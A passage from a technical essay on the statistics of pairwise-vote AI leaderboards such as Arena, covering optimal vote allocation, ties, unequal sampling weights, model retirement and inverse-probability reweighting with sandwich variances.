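$$N\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\,V_{ij} \le v-1$$

for every pair, including pairs that get no votes. For pairs that do get votes, the two sides are equal. If the left side is larger than $v-1$ for some pair, moving votes to that pair would shrink the confidence region.

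For models of equal strength, the even split passes this test. As their strengths diverge, the optimum first shifts votes towards the closer pairs and then drops some pairs. Kahle and colleagues give an example with four models whose range of strengths widens while they stay at 0%, 40%, 80% and 100% of it. The best design uses all six pairs until the range reaches about 300 Elo points, then five pairs, then four from about 460 points and three from about 630.

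Connecting four models takes at least three pairs. Kahle and colleagues proved that a D-optimal design with only $v-1$ pairs for $v$ models is always a path, with the same number of votes on each pair. The equivalence theorem also implies that the path follows the ranking, so raters compare each model only with the models directly above and below it. A star design, which compares every other model with one baseline, is therefore never D-optimal for four or more models, whatever their scores.

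In the four-model example, the even split needs twice as many votes as the path for the same precision when the gaps are very large. Only votes between neighbours still matter then, and the even split gives each of the three neighbouring pairs a sixth of the votes, while the path gives each a third. By the same reasoning, the even split needs $v/2$ times as many votes for $v$ models, or ten times as many for 20 models.

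### Three models with scores 0, 1 and 3

Suppose models A, B and C have scores of 0, 1 and 3 in log-odds. B is then 174 Elo points above A, and C is 347 points above B. B beats A in 73% of votes, C beats B in 88%, and C beats A in 95%. The information per vote is 0.197 for A–B, 0.105 for B–C and 0.045 for A–C.

The D-optimal design gives half of the votes to A–B, half to B–C and none to A–C. With 300 votes, the variances for A–B and B–C are 0.0339 and 0.0635, and the variance for A–C is their sum, 0.0974. Multiplying each variance by 300 and by the information per vote gives 2.00 for A–B, 2.00 for B–C and 1.32 for A–C. None of these values exceeds the limit of $v - 1 = 2$, so the design meets the condition for D-optimality.

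The same calculation for the even split gives 2.59, 2.22 and 1.19. The three values average 2, as Foster's theorem requires, but two exceed the limit, so the organiser should move votes from A–C to the other pairs.

For three models, the D-optimal design drops the widest pair exactly when a chain of one vote on each of the other two pairs has a variance no larger than that of one direct vote. Here, one direct vote on A–C has a variance of 1/0.045, or about 22, and a chain with one vote on A–B and one on B–C has a variance of $5.1 + 9.5 = 14.6$. The ratio of the chain's variance to the direct vote's is 0.66, so the optimal design is the path A–B–C.

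A design's D-efficiency is the determinant of its information matrix divided by the determinant for the optimal design, with the ratio raised to the power $1/(v-1)$. A design with an efficiency of one half needs twice as many votes as the optimal design. The even split's determinant is 0.738 times the optimal one, so its efficiency is the square root of 0.738, or 0.86, and it needs about 16% more votes.

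The A-criterion, the average variance of the differences, gives a slightly different answer. It also drops A–C, but it gives B–C more votes than A–B to make up for the lower information in each. These are the standard errors in Elo points for 300 votes:

| Allocation | Votes on A–B, B–C, A–C | A–B | B–C | A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 100, 100, 100 | 36 | 46 | 52 |
| D-optimal | 150, 150, 0 | 32 | 44 | 54 |
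| A-optimal | 127, 173, 0 | 35 | 41 | 54 |

In this example, the even split needs only about 6% more votes than the best allocation to reach the same average variance, even though it gives a third of the votes to a pair that the best allocation never compares. The even split is also the most precise of the three allocations for A–C.

### How much an even split loses on a leaderboard

The gaps in that example are large for a leaderboard. A and C are 521 points apart, while the leader on Arena's text list of November 22, 2026, was 222 points ahead of the small model Granite 4.1 8B.

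Suppose 20 models are spread evenly over 222 rating points and every pair gets the same number of votes. The average vote then carries 93% as much information as a vote between equally strong models, which carries the maximum of 0.25. This even split has a D-efficiency of at least 92%. The true figure is higher, because the bound assumes that the best allocation gets 0.25 from every vote, which it cannot. With 19,000 votes, the typical standard error of a difference between two models is about 11.4 points, compared with 11.0 if all the models were equally strong. If the 20 models were spread over 400 points, the lower bound on D-efficiency would be about 80%.

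The 20 models are also far too close together for the optimum to be a path. If they were evenly spaced, neighbours would have to be at least 184 points apart, which would require a range of about 3,500 points.

Sports data show a similar result. Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians*, recast the search for a D-optimal design as a problem for which fast algorithms already exist. They applied this method to 633 matches between 13 teams in cricket's Indian Premier League. The teams' estimated strengths covered about 240 Elo points, close to the range on the leaderboard. An even split of the matches would have had a D-efficiency of 98.8%, against 77.5% for the matches actually played, so the uneven schedule, drawn up for other reasons, lost far more efficiency than ignoring the differences in strength would have.

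Röttger and colleagues also ran simulations with six items in blocks of three, where the rater picks the best item in each block. They drew the scores at random from a normal distribution and measured the D-efficiency of using every block equally often. It averaged 99.4% when the scores had a standard deviation of 87 Elo points, 89% at 174 and 54% at 347. As with pairs, efficiency barely drops at first and then falls steeply as the scores spread out, although the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

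An organiser who suspects a wide range of scores can first run a small screening experiment to estimate them, then use the design that is best for those estimates, as Kahle and colleagues suggest. The organiser can also use a rule that updates the allocation as votes arrive. Graßhoff and Schwabe propose designs that maximise the lowest efficiency over all possible scores.

If the organiser has no idea which models are stronger, an even split is the safest allocation, because no other allocation has a higher worst-case efficiency. This follows from the relabelling argument that gave the floor for linear measurements, since averaging a design over the relabellings cannot reduce its worst-case efficiency with votes either. The case for an even split is still somewhat different for votes than for crop yields, because with votes another allocation would usually be better for the true scores.

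### Which comparison networks work with limited votes

All these variances are large-sample approximations. When there are few votes, a model can win all of its comparisons and get an infinite score, a possibility that the information matrix does not reflect. Other researchers look for guarantees that hold for a limited number of votes and for any network of compared pairs.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied the minimax error, which is the smallest worst-case error that any estimation method can achieve. They assumed a limit on how far apart the scores can be, because without one the worst-case error is infinite. With that limit, the total squared error over all $v$ scores is at least of the order of $v^2/N$, and maximum likelihood achieves this order on a good network. The order is the same if raters give numerical measurements of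 the differences instead of votes. Although a vote conveys at most one bit, measurements reduce the error by only a constant factor, which does not grow as the data accumulate.

The networks fall into two groups:

- The complete network, the star, the network that connects every model in one group with every model in another, and sparse but well-connected networks called expanders all reach the order $v^2/N$.
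- On a path, a ring or a barbell (two fully compared groups joined by a single pair), the worst-case error is at least of the order $v^3/N$.

These results ignore constant factors, so they can't distinguish the even split from the star, although the star doubles the variance of most differences. They are more useful for ruling out bad networks. Suppose an organiser splits 20 models into two groups of ten, compares all pairs within each group and joins the groups by one pair. With 19,000 votes, each of the 91 pairs gets about 209 votes. If the models are equally strong, the standard error is 11 points for differences within a group, the same as with the even split over all 190 pairs, but up to 28 points for differences between groups. A leaderboard could have this problem if it retired one generation of models soon after the next arrived.

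The path does poorly in the setting of Shah and colleagues, who keep the total range fixed as the number of models grows. Kahle and colleagues found that a path can be D-optimal when neighbouring models are far apart, so that the total range grows with the number of models. If 20 models lie within 222 points and each link in the path gets 1,000 votes, the estimated difference between the top and bottom models has a standard error of 48 points, more than four times that of the even split.

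The structure of the network matters much less if the aim is to predict votes on the same mix of pairs. Shah and colleagues found that an error measure closely related to such predictions has the same order, $v/N$, on every connected network. A barbell makes it hard to compare the groups, but few of those predictions require comparing them.

Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) linked the finite-sample error to effective resistance in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*. Their method takes the logarithm of the observed win ratio for each pair and fits the scores by least squares. When every compared pair has many votes, the relative error is at most proportional to the square root of the ratio of resistance to votes per pair. They also proved that no method can do much better, apart from factors that depend on how unequal the models are, so resistance is the right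 quantity to look at for votes as well as measurements.

Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama's first method gives every pair the same weight in the fit, even pairs whose win ratio is very uncertain. Their later paper, *Minimax Rate for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model* (2020), bases the weights on the observed outcomes and achieves the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

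The 2019 guarantee requires the number of votes per pair to grow with the number of pairs in the network. An even split of Arena's votes, at about 102 per pair, probably falls outside it. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, cover that situation better, because their theory works with many models and few votes per pair. They proved that the maximum-likelihood error for model $i$ is approximately

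$$\hat s_i - s_i \approx \frac{\text{wins of } i - \text{expected wins of } i}{\sum_j n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}.$$

The variance of a score is then roughly 1 divided by the total information in that model's own votes. For 20 equally strong models with 1,900 votes each, that total is 475, so the difference between two models' scores has a variance of about 2/475, or 0.0042. The exact value, computed from the Laplacian, is 0.0040. An organiser can therefore estimate a model's error bar from its number of votes and the strength of its opponents, without inverting a matrix.

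Gao and colleagues assume that the organiser picks pairs at random, all with the same probability. Such a random network is almost certain to be connected once the average number of opponents per model is clearly above $\ln v$, which is about 6 for 427 models. Their theorem requires slightly more, because the number of opponents must grow faster than $(\ln v)^{1.5}$, which is about 15 for 427 models. The theorem also allows unequal probabilities, provided the largest is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest. Arena does not meet this condition, because it retires its older models. Fang and colleagues list a unified theory for uneven networks among the field's open problems.

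A connected network of comparisons is enough to estimate the scores only because the Bradley–Terry model lets score differences add up along a chain. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) examines weaker assumptions, under which the AI models have a true order but no scores that determine every win probability. Under these assumptions, some connected networks cannot give a consistent estimate even with unlimited votes. The problem arises when a large share of the AI models are never compared with each other. This happens in a star and in the design that compares every model in one group with every model in another, even though the latter came within 3% of the variance floor under the linear model. Splitting the comparisons evenly over all pairs avoids this problem.

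### What ties change

Arena's visitors can also vote for a tie, which the Bradley–Terry formula does not allow. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, report that Chiang and colleagues counted each tie as half a win for both models. The alternative is to give ties their own probability. In a model that Roger Davidson published in 1970, with $d$ for the score difference and $\nu$ for a parameter that sets how common ties are,

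$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu}, \qquad P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu}.$$

Ties are most likely between equally strong AI models. When a vote is not a tie, the odds of a win are the same as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose raters declare a tie in 30% of votes between equal models. These ties give no information about which model is better, so the information per vote falls from 0.25 to 0.175. With 50 equal models and 100,000 votes, the standard error of a rating difference rises from 7.7 to 9.2 Elo points.

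Counting ties as half-wins gives a standard error that looks better, at 6.4 points, but it also shrinks the scores, so a gap of 100 points in Davidson's model becomes about 70. The usual Bradley–Terry formula would still give 7.7 points, because it treats every vote as a win or a loss, and its error bars would be about 20% too wide.

A tie between unequal models carries information because it is evidence that the gap is small. At a gap of 400 points, a vote in Davidson's model carries 0.093 units of information, slightly more than the 0.083 without ties. This is 53% of the information from a vote on an even pair, compared with 33% without ties. Ties therefore make the information per vote more equal across pairs, which reduces the loss from dividing votes evenly among them.

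These figures depend on using a single tie parameter for all pairs. When Ameli and colleagues fitted Davidson's model and a similar one to Arena's votes, the errors for ties exceeded 10%. They then let the parameter vary by pair, as the sum of a contribution from each of the two AI models compared, and the errors fell by a factor of about 100. If some pairs tie more often than others, the information per vote varies even among pairs of equally strong models, so an even split of votes is no longer exactly optimal for them either.

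## Unequal sampling of models on public leaderboards

Models near the top of a leaderboard are usually so close in strength that splitting votes evenly among them loses little. Arena still shows some models far more often than others, partly to rate new models quickly and partly to give visitors good answers. It also retires old models, which then receive no more votes.

### Arena's sampling weights

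Arena's organisers control the allocation through sampling weights. A model's weight sets how often the site draws it for a battle, Arena's word for one comparison. In a policy dated May 27, 2025, LMArena, as the site then called itself, published these weights:

- 5 for a new model, until it has 3,000 votes
- 3 for each of the ten models with the highest scores
- 1 for other models

The weight of 5 gets new models onto the leaderboard sooner. Suppose 50 models are already active, ten with a weight of 3 and forty with a weight of 1. A new model with a weight of 5 takes part in about 13% of battles, so it collects its 3,000 votes after about 23,000 battles. With a weight of 1, it would need about 105,000 battles. After 3,000 votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength, its score has a standard error of about 6 Elo points.

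Arena has since replaced these numbers with a looser rule. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, a public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform", with increases for some models, such as new and leading ones. An undated version doesn't mention new and leading models, but allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". It is probably later, because it also covers agent mode, and Arena launched its agent leaderboard in June 2026. Neither version gives the size of the adjustments, so outsiders can't work out the allocation from the policy.

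In both versions, Arena promises that every battle will include at least one publicly available model and that at least 20% of battles will be between two public models. The rest can include unreleased models that developers are testing. For comparing public models, a battle with an unreleased model is worth about half as much as a battle between two public ones, because it tests only one public model. If Arena kept to the 20% minimum and spread the battles evenly, the estimated differences between public models would have about 69% more variance than if every battle were between public models. This assumes that battles with unreleased models count in the fit. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, battles with models missing from the leaderboard, such as retired models, do count.

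### How often models appeared in practice

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured the allocation from outside. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on Arena. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked the models who they were. For each model they calculated the share of a day's battles in which it appeared. These are the highest daily shares for any model from seven developers:

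| Developer | Highest daily share | Battles observed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 34.2% | 52 of 152 |
| OpenAI | 34.0% | 34 of 100 |
| xAI | 22.0% | 22 of 100 |
| Meta | 17.9% | 27 of 151 |
| Anthropic | 16.2% | 29 of 179 |
| Allen AI | 3.4% | 6 of 175 |
| Reka | 3.3% | 5 of 151 |

With 50 active models, an even split would put each model in 4% of battles. The figures for Allen AI and Reka are close to that, while the top figures are more than eight times as high.

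The daily samples are small, so five appearances in 151 battles are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 8%, and 34 in 100 with a rate of 25% to 44%. Taking the maximum also tends to give developers with many models higher figures, since each model and each day is another chance of a high one. Neither problem can explain a tenfold gap, and the May 2025 weights can't either, since they would give even a new model only about 13% of battles in the 50-model example. The site probably favoured some models more strongly in early 2025 than under the later policy.

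Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the user experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of the best models. It did not dispute the measured rates. The data partly support its explanation. Anthropic's models ranged from 1.7% for the older Claude 3 Opus to 16.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two recent models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, each reached about 13%. But a March 2025 version of Allen AI's OLMo 2 reached only 3.3%, even though Singh and colleagues observed it that same month. If Arena favoured new models, it should have shown this one more often, unless the model joined the site partway through the day.

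Sampling rates also affect how much data developers receive, because a company that serves its own model to Arena sees every prompt the model gets. Singh and colleagues estimated that proprietary models had received 61.4% of the data, open-weight models 29.7% and fully open-source models 8.9%. Anyone can download models in the last two groups, but open-weight models have more restrictive licences. Arena quoted the open-source figure as 8.8% and objected that it left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. It put the share of all open models at 40.9%.

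The two open groups in the study together received 38.6% of the data, so the two sides hardly disagree about the numbers. Singh, Nan and colleagues still gave the proprietary share as 61.4% in their slides for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The study covered 243 models, 124 of them open, so the average proprietary model received about 1.7 times as much data as the average open one.

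The extra data may help developers improve their models' scores. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that the result is weak evidence about scores from human votes, because the benchmark uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge.

### The variance cost of unequal weights

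The loss of statistical precision from unequal sampling weights has a simple formula if the chance of drawing a pair is proportional to the product of the two models' weights. Drawing one model by weight, and then a second from the rest in the same way, allocates comparisons almost identically as long as no model has a large share of the total weight.

Let $q_i$ be the sampling weight of model $i$ and $Q$ the sum of all the weights. The pair $i$–$j$ gets $n_{ij} = c\,q_i q_j$ votes for some constant $c$. If the models are equally strong, every vote carries the same information, and the Laplacian in units of one vote has the entries

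$$L_{ii} = c\,q_i(Q - q_i), \qquad L_{ij} = -c\,q_i q_j.$$

To find the effective resistance between models $i$ and $j$, send one unit of current in at $i$ and out at $j$. If each model $k$ has voltage $x_k$, the net current that enters the network at $k$ is

$$c\,q_k\left(Q x_k - \sum_l q_l x_l\right).$$

Now try $x_i = 1/(cQq_i)$ and $x_j = -1/(cQq_j)$, with a voltage of zero at every other model. The sum in the bracket vanishes, because the contributions of $i$ and $j$ cancel. The current is then 1 at $i$, −1 at $j$ and zero everywhere else, as required. The resistance is the voltage difference $x_i - x_j$. Since the total number of votes is $N = c\,(Q^2 - \sum_k q_k^2)/2$, the result is

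$$V_{ij} = \frac{Q^2 - \sum_k q_k^2}{2QN}\left(\frac{1}{q_i} + \frac{1}{q_j}\right),$$

times the variance of one vote. Each model contributes its own term, $1/q$, whichever model it is compared with. With equal weights, the formula reduces to the $(v-1)/N$ of a balanced design.

For the 50 active models, $Q$ is 70 and the sum of the squared weights is 130, so the fraction in front of the bracket is $4{,}770/(140N)$, or about $34.1/N$. The table shows the variances for this case and for three other weights of the top ten. Dividing each entry by $N$ gives the variance in units of one vote.

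| Weight of each top-ten model | Two top models | One top, one other | Two others | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (balanced) | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 29.3 | 44.0 | 58.7 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 22.7 | 45.4 | 68.1 | 59.1 |
| 5 | 17.4 | 52.1 | 86.8 | 72.9 |

Giving the top ten models a weight of 3 raises the average variance about 20% above that of a balanced design. The variance falls by more than half for comparisons between two top models, and slightly for comparisons between a top model and another model. It rises for the 780 pairs without a top model, which are 64% of all pairs.

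With 100,000 votes, the weighted allocation gives a standard error of 5.2 Elo points between two top models, 7.4 between a top model and one of the other forty, and 9.1 between two of the other forty. An even split gives 7.7 for every pair. The even split would need about 216,000 votes to compare the top models as precisely. The weighted allocation would need about 139,000 votes to match the even split's precision for the other forty.

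The even split is therefore right for an organiser who wants the whole ranking to be equally reliable, for example because many users choose among small, cheap models. Extra weight for the leaders suits a site whose readers mostly want to know which model is best. This weighting is a compromise. Putting all the votes on the 45 pairs among the top ten would cut the variance for those pairs from $22.7/N$ to $9/N$, but the other forty models would get no votes, and the organiser would not notice if one of them belonged in the top ten.

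Vote totals differ partly because of weights and partly because some models have been on the leaderboard longer. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, lists the top two text models in early September 2026 as Claude Fable 5, with 27,189 votes, and a version of Claude Opus 4.6, with 72,099. Opus 4.6 had more votes mainly because it joined in February and Fable 5 joined in June. Both had collected roughly 300 to 350 votes a day since joining.

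### What retirement does to the comparison network

A retired model has a sampling weight of zero. Under the May 2025 policy, the site could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" more than three providers offered better models at the same price or less. By April 2026, the listed grounds for retirement were that the public can no longer use the model, its series has a newer one, or several providers offer cheaper and strictly better models.

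Singh and colleagues found that retirement was much more common than Arena's records showed. The site's code listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles between March 3 and April 23, 2025. Including unannounced retirements, the site had retired 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones. Arena did not include these figures in its list of factual errors. It promised to explain retirement more clearly and mark the retired models, and in the May 2025 policy it announced a public list from June 15.

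Retiring models makes sense for a site whose visitors choose among current ones. If Arena spread 100,000 new votes evenly over 30 active models, each difference estimated from those votes alone would have a variance of $29/N$. Spreading them over all 427 models on its November list would give $426/N$, almost 15 times as much. New models also arrive quickly. According to Arena, 13 joined the text leaderboard in September 2026.

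The cost is that raters can compare two models directly only if both are active at the same time. Suppose that 30 models are active in each period and raters compare all their pairs equally often. At every changeover, the site keeps $k$ of the 30 for one more period and replaces the rest. Take two models that were each active in only one period, with $g$ changeovers between them. If they are equally strong, the variance of their estimated difference is

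$$1 + \frac{g}{k}$$

times the variance for two such models from the same period. The surviving models are the only link between one period and the next. Averaging over $k$ survivors reduces the error of that link, but each changeover adds a new error.

The next table gives the standard errors in Elo points for 100,000 votes per period. For two models from the same period, the standard error is 5.9 points.

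| Models kept at each changeover | One changeover apart | Twelve changeovers apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 21.3 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 8.8 |

If three models remained from each period to the next, the site would rate 354 models over 13 periods, and raters would never compare 91% of the pairs. The scores would still be fairly precise, even across all 13 periods. One model that remains links two periods far more strongly than the single compared pair linked the two groups of ten in the earlier example, because raters compare that model with every other model in both periods.

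Sparse networks can still produce wrong rankings. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among seven models with true scores between 1,000 and 1,450. The fitted ranking matched the true one when every pair of models could be compared, but the bottom four came out in the wrong order when each model could be compared with only some of the others. They warn that retiring models could even split Arena's network in two, but they do not show that it has.

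A more serious difficulty is that the chain works only if a difference in scores means the same thing in every period, and visitors' prompts change over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model that was good at Russian or Chinese cannot benefit from this shift. More votes would not correct the resulting error. If changing prompts added an error of 3 points in the same direction at each changeover, the score difference between models 12 changeovers apart would be off by 36 points, several times the standard errors in most of the table.

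In a second simulation by Singh and colleagues, retiring one of four models halfway through changed the order of the other three. The models competed on two kinds of task, with the first kind dominating the first 1,000 battles and the second gradually taking over in the next 1,000. The conditions were extreme, since one model beat the retired one 90% of the time on the first kind of task and only 20% on the second. The simulation does not estimate how much retirement reorders the rankings on Arena.

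Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used real votes to study how much a ranking depends on a single model. They deleted the most influential of 64 models from a set of 57,477 Arena votes, along with all its votes, which were 6.2% of the total. Of the 63 remaining models, 28 changed rank, one of them by ten places. Most moves were small, since only about 30 of the 1,953 remaining pairs swapped order (Kendall's τ fell by 0.03). Across seven datasets, the best predictor of a model's influence was how well connected it was to the others.

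Arena keeps a retired model's old votes in the fit instead of deleting them, so the links those votes provide between models remain. But raters can no longer compare the retired model with newer ones.

An organiser can avoid long chains by keeping a few models active permanently. In the example with 30 active models, $k$ permanent models would hold the variance between any two periods at $1 + 1/k$ times the variance within one, regardless of the number of changeovers. Three permanent models would reduce the standard error across 12 changeovers from 13.2 to 6.8 points. Raters would also compare the permanent models with every new model on current prompts, which would reveal part of any drift.

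Permanent models would gradually fall behind the newest ones, but a vote between models 200 rating points apart still carries 73% as much information as a vote between equally rated models. The organiser must also be able to keep running the permanent models, so open-weight models are the natural choice because their developers cannot withdraw them. However, Singh and colleagues found that the site retired a larger share of open-weight models than of proprietary ones.

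## Reweighting unequal samples and what the score then means

Unequal sampling makes an arena's scores somewhat less precise even if the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes perfectly. If the model is wrong, the sampling also changes what the scores estimate, and collecting more votes does not correct this.

Suppose that A beats B in 60% of votes, B beats C in 60% and C beats A in 60%. Since no scores can describe a cycle, the fit has to compromise, and the number of votes on each pair decides where the compromise falls. With many votes in the proportions shown, the fitted scores in Elo points are:

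| Votes on A–B, B–C, C–A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 100 : 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 : 100 : 100 | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| 100 : 300 : 100 | 0 | +20 | −20 |
| 100 : 100 : 300 | −20 | 0 | +20 |

The organiser can make any of the three models rank first by sampling one pair more often, even though the raters' preferences are the same in every row.

The maximum-likelihood scores explain why. For every model $i$ they satisfy

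$$\sum_{j} n_{ij}\left(\hat p_{ij} - \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}\right) = 0,$$

where $\hat p_{ij}$ is the share of its votes against $j$ that $i$ won. Each bracket is the difference between an observed win rate and the predicted one. If Bradley–Terry is right, the true scores make every bracket zero, apart from chance, and the vote counts $n_{ij}$ affect only the precision. If it is wrong, some brackets stay above or below zero, and the vote counts determine how they cancel.

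Even without a cycle, the scores can depend on which pairs raters compare. Suppose A, B and C are equally good on half of all prompts, and on the other half A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400. Over all prompts, A beats B in 70% of votes and B beats C in 70%. From those two results, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C in 85% of votes, but A actually wins 75%. If raters compare only A with B and B with C, A comes out 302 points ahead of C. If they compare only A with C, the lead is 186 points, and if they split votes evenly over the three pairs, it is 230.

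Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, found signs of such a mixture in about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models. When they fitted scores to votes in one language or language family, the scores were spread far more widely than those fitted to random groups of votes. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, ranked last in Afro-Asiatic languages. They accepted groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than one per model, so part of these differences must be chance.

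### What a balanced design fixes

With an even split, the equation above makes each model's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. The predicted total rises with the model's score, so ranking models by score also ranks them by average win rate. Even when Bradley–Terry is wrong, the score can therefore be read as the model's average win rate against the other models on the list, converted to the Elo scale.

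The scores can still be wrong about every pair. In the cycle, the balanced fit gives all three models the same score and so predicts 50% for every pair, but the actual split in each pair is 60 to 40.

The score also depends on which models are on the list. Suppose the cycle gains a fourth model, D, that performs exactly like B, losing to A in 60% of votes, beating C in 60% and splitting its votes with B evenly. A now has two opponents it usually beats, so its average win rate rises from 50% to 53%, while C's falls to 47%. The balanced fit puts A 35 points ahead of C, although the two were level before D was added and the win rates among the first three models have not changed.

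### Inverse-probability weighting and the sandwich variance

An organiser who has already collected an uneven set of votes can try to recover the balanced target afterwards. Chiang and colleagues define Arena's target as the Bradley–Terry scores that would fit best if every pair were equally likely. To estimate them, they minimise

$$\sum_{t} \frac{1}{P(A_t)}\,\ell_t(s).$$

Here $A_t$ is the pair in vote $t$, $P(A_t)$ is the probability of drawing that pair, and $\ell_t(s)$ is the negative log probability of the observed outcome under the scores $s$. A pair with probability $P$ receives a share $P$ of the votes on average, and each of those votes has weight $1/P$, so every pair has the same total weight on average. With this weighting, each A–B vote in the second row of the table would count a third as much as a vote on another pair, and the three scores would return to zero.

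The usual variance formula assumes that the model is right and that all votes count equally. The sandwich formula drops both assumptions. Let $x_t$ be a list with 1 for the first model in vote $t$, −1 for the second and 0 for all others. Write $w_t$ for the weight of the vote, $\hat p_t$ for the fitted probability that the first model wins, and $H_t$ for the outcome, 1 or 0. Then

$$V = B^- M B^-, \qquad B = \sum_t w_t\,\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)\,x_t x_t^\top, \qquad M = \sum_t w_t^2\,(H_t-\hat p_t)^2\,x_t x_t^\top.$$

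$M$ measures the observed scatter of the votes around the fit. It sits between two copies of $B^-$ in $V$, which is why $V$ is called a sandwich estimator. If every weight is 1 and the model is right, $M$ and $B$ are equal on average, and $V$ reduces to the inverse of the information matrix.

The sandwich estimator corrects the error bars but doesn't change the value the score converges to. With 300 votes on A–B for every 100 on the other pairs, the sandwich intervals from an unweighted fit would narrow around 20 points for A as votes accumulated, and only the weights bring the estimate back to zero.

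Chiang and colleagues compared sandwich intervals with intervals from the bootstrap, which refits the scores to many resampled copies of the votes. In a replay of 213,576 Arena votes, the sandwich intervals were wider but more stable in small samples, and narrower in large ones. In simulations, they contained the true scores about as often as intended, whatever the number of models. But the simulated votes came from a Bradley–Terry model, so the simulations did not test the sandwich on votes that depart from that model, which is the case it is designed for.

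### What Arena reweights

Although the 2024 paper chose sandwich intervals, the leaderboard used the bootstrap until July 23, 2025, when LMArena announced a closed formula for its intervals. The formula gave nearly the same results with a fraction of the computation. LMArena also announced an improved scheme that weights battles inversely to how often they appear. It has since published the code behind its leaderboards as an open-source package and described the weighting as a way to treat models with fewer battles fairly.

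Neither announcement gives a formula. "How often they appear" could refer to the pair, as in Chiang and colleagues' likelihood, or to each model in the pair. The two interpretations give nearly the same weights if the site draws pairs in proportion to the product of the models' sampling weights, but they differ for models that were active at different times. The example code on the page for LMArena's *Arena-Rank* package sets no weighting option, and the page does not specify whether weighting is on by default.

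On either reading, the weights come from observed frequencies instead of the probabilities the site used. Moondra and colleagues did the same with pair frequencies. Using observed frequencies is no drawback where every pair has votes. Dividing by a pair's observed count gives each pair exactly the same total weight, whereas dividing by its probability lets the totals vary by chance.

### Do the scores "remain unbiased"?

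According to the policy of April 30, 2026, Arena reweights samples so that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased".

No Bradley–Terry score from a finite number of votes is strictly unbiased, because the log-odds of observed win rates do not average out to the true log-odds, even though the win rates themselves average out to the true win rate. If one model leads another by 400 points and the pair has 100 votes, the estimated lead is about 9 points too high on average, leaving aside the roughly 1-in-14,000 chance that the stronger model wins every vote and gets an infinite score. This bias hardly matters next to the standard error of 60 points, and doubling the number of votes roughly halves it.

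Chiang and colleagues estimate a pair's win rate by dividing each win by the probability of drawing that pair, then averaging over all votes, with votes on other pairs counted as zero. The estimate is unbiased at any sample size, as long as the organiser knows the probabilities and none of them is zero.

Arena's statement is more reasonable as a claim about large samples. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the scores converge to the true ones under any sampling that connects the models, with or without weights. If it is wrong, the weighted scores converge to the balanced target as long as the site keeps drawing every pair. For the win rates, Chiang and colleagues require that each pair's probability of being drawn stays above a fixed positive floor and converges to a limit.

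Retiring a model breaks this condition by setting the probability of some pairs to zero. The weight $1/P$ is then undefined for those pairs, and they have no votes to weight. In the example with two kinds of prompt, suppose the site retired C before A arrived, so raters compared each of them with B but never compared A with C. Equal weights on the two remaining pairs give A a lead of 302 points, although the balanced target is 230. Most of the pairs on Arena's November list have this problem. The weighted fit therefore estimates an average over only the pairs that raters compared, which depend on past retirement decisions.

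Adding new models also changes the target, as adding D did in the cycle. This would happen even if the site had collected the same number of votes on every pair.

Finally, weighting by pair cannot correct for differences in prompts. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and it has counted their votes since May 12. According to Arena, the prompts in these battles are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena found two biases in these votes, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same developer as the chat's earlier answers, and added terms to the fit for both. A model that retired before March has no votes on these prompts, so reweighting its old votes cannot show how it would have handled them.

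### The price when Bradley–Terry is right

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the weighted and unweighted fits estimate the same scores, and weighting only adds noise to the estimates. The amount of added noise can be calculated with the sandwich variance formula.

Take $v$ equally strong models and weight each vote on the pair $i$–$j$ by $1/n_{ij}$. Every pair then contributes equally to $B$, which equals $\tfrac14(vI-J)$, so $B^-$ multiplies every contrast by $4/v$. In $M$, the squared weights leave each pair with a contribution of $1/n_{ij}$, so $M$ is a quarter of a Laplacian $K$ whose lines have the weights $1/n_{ij}$. Multiplying the three factors gives

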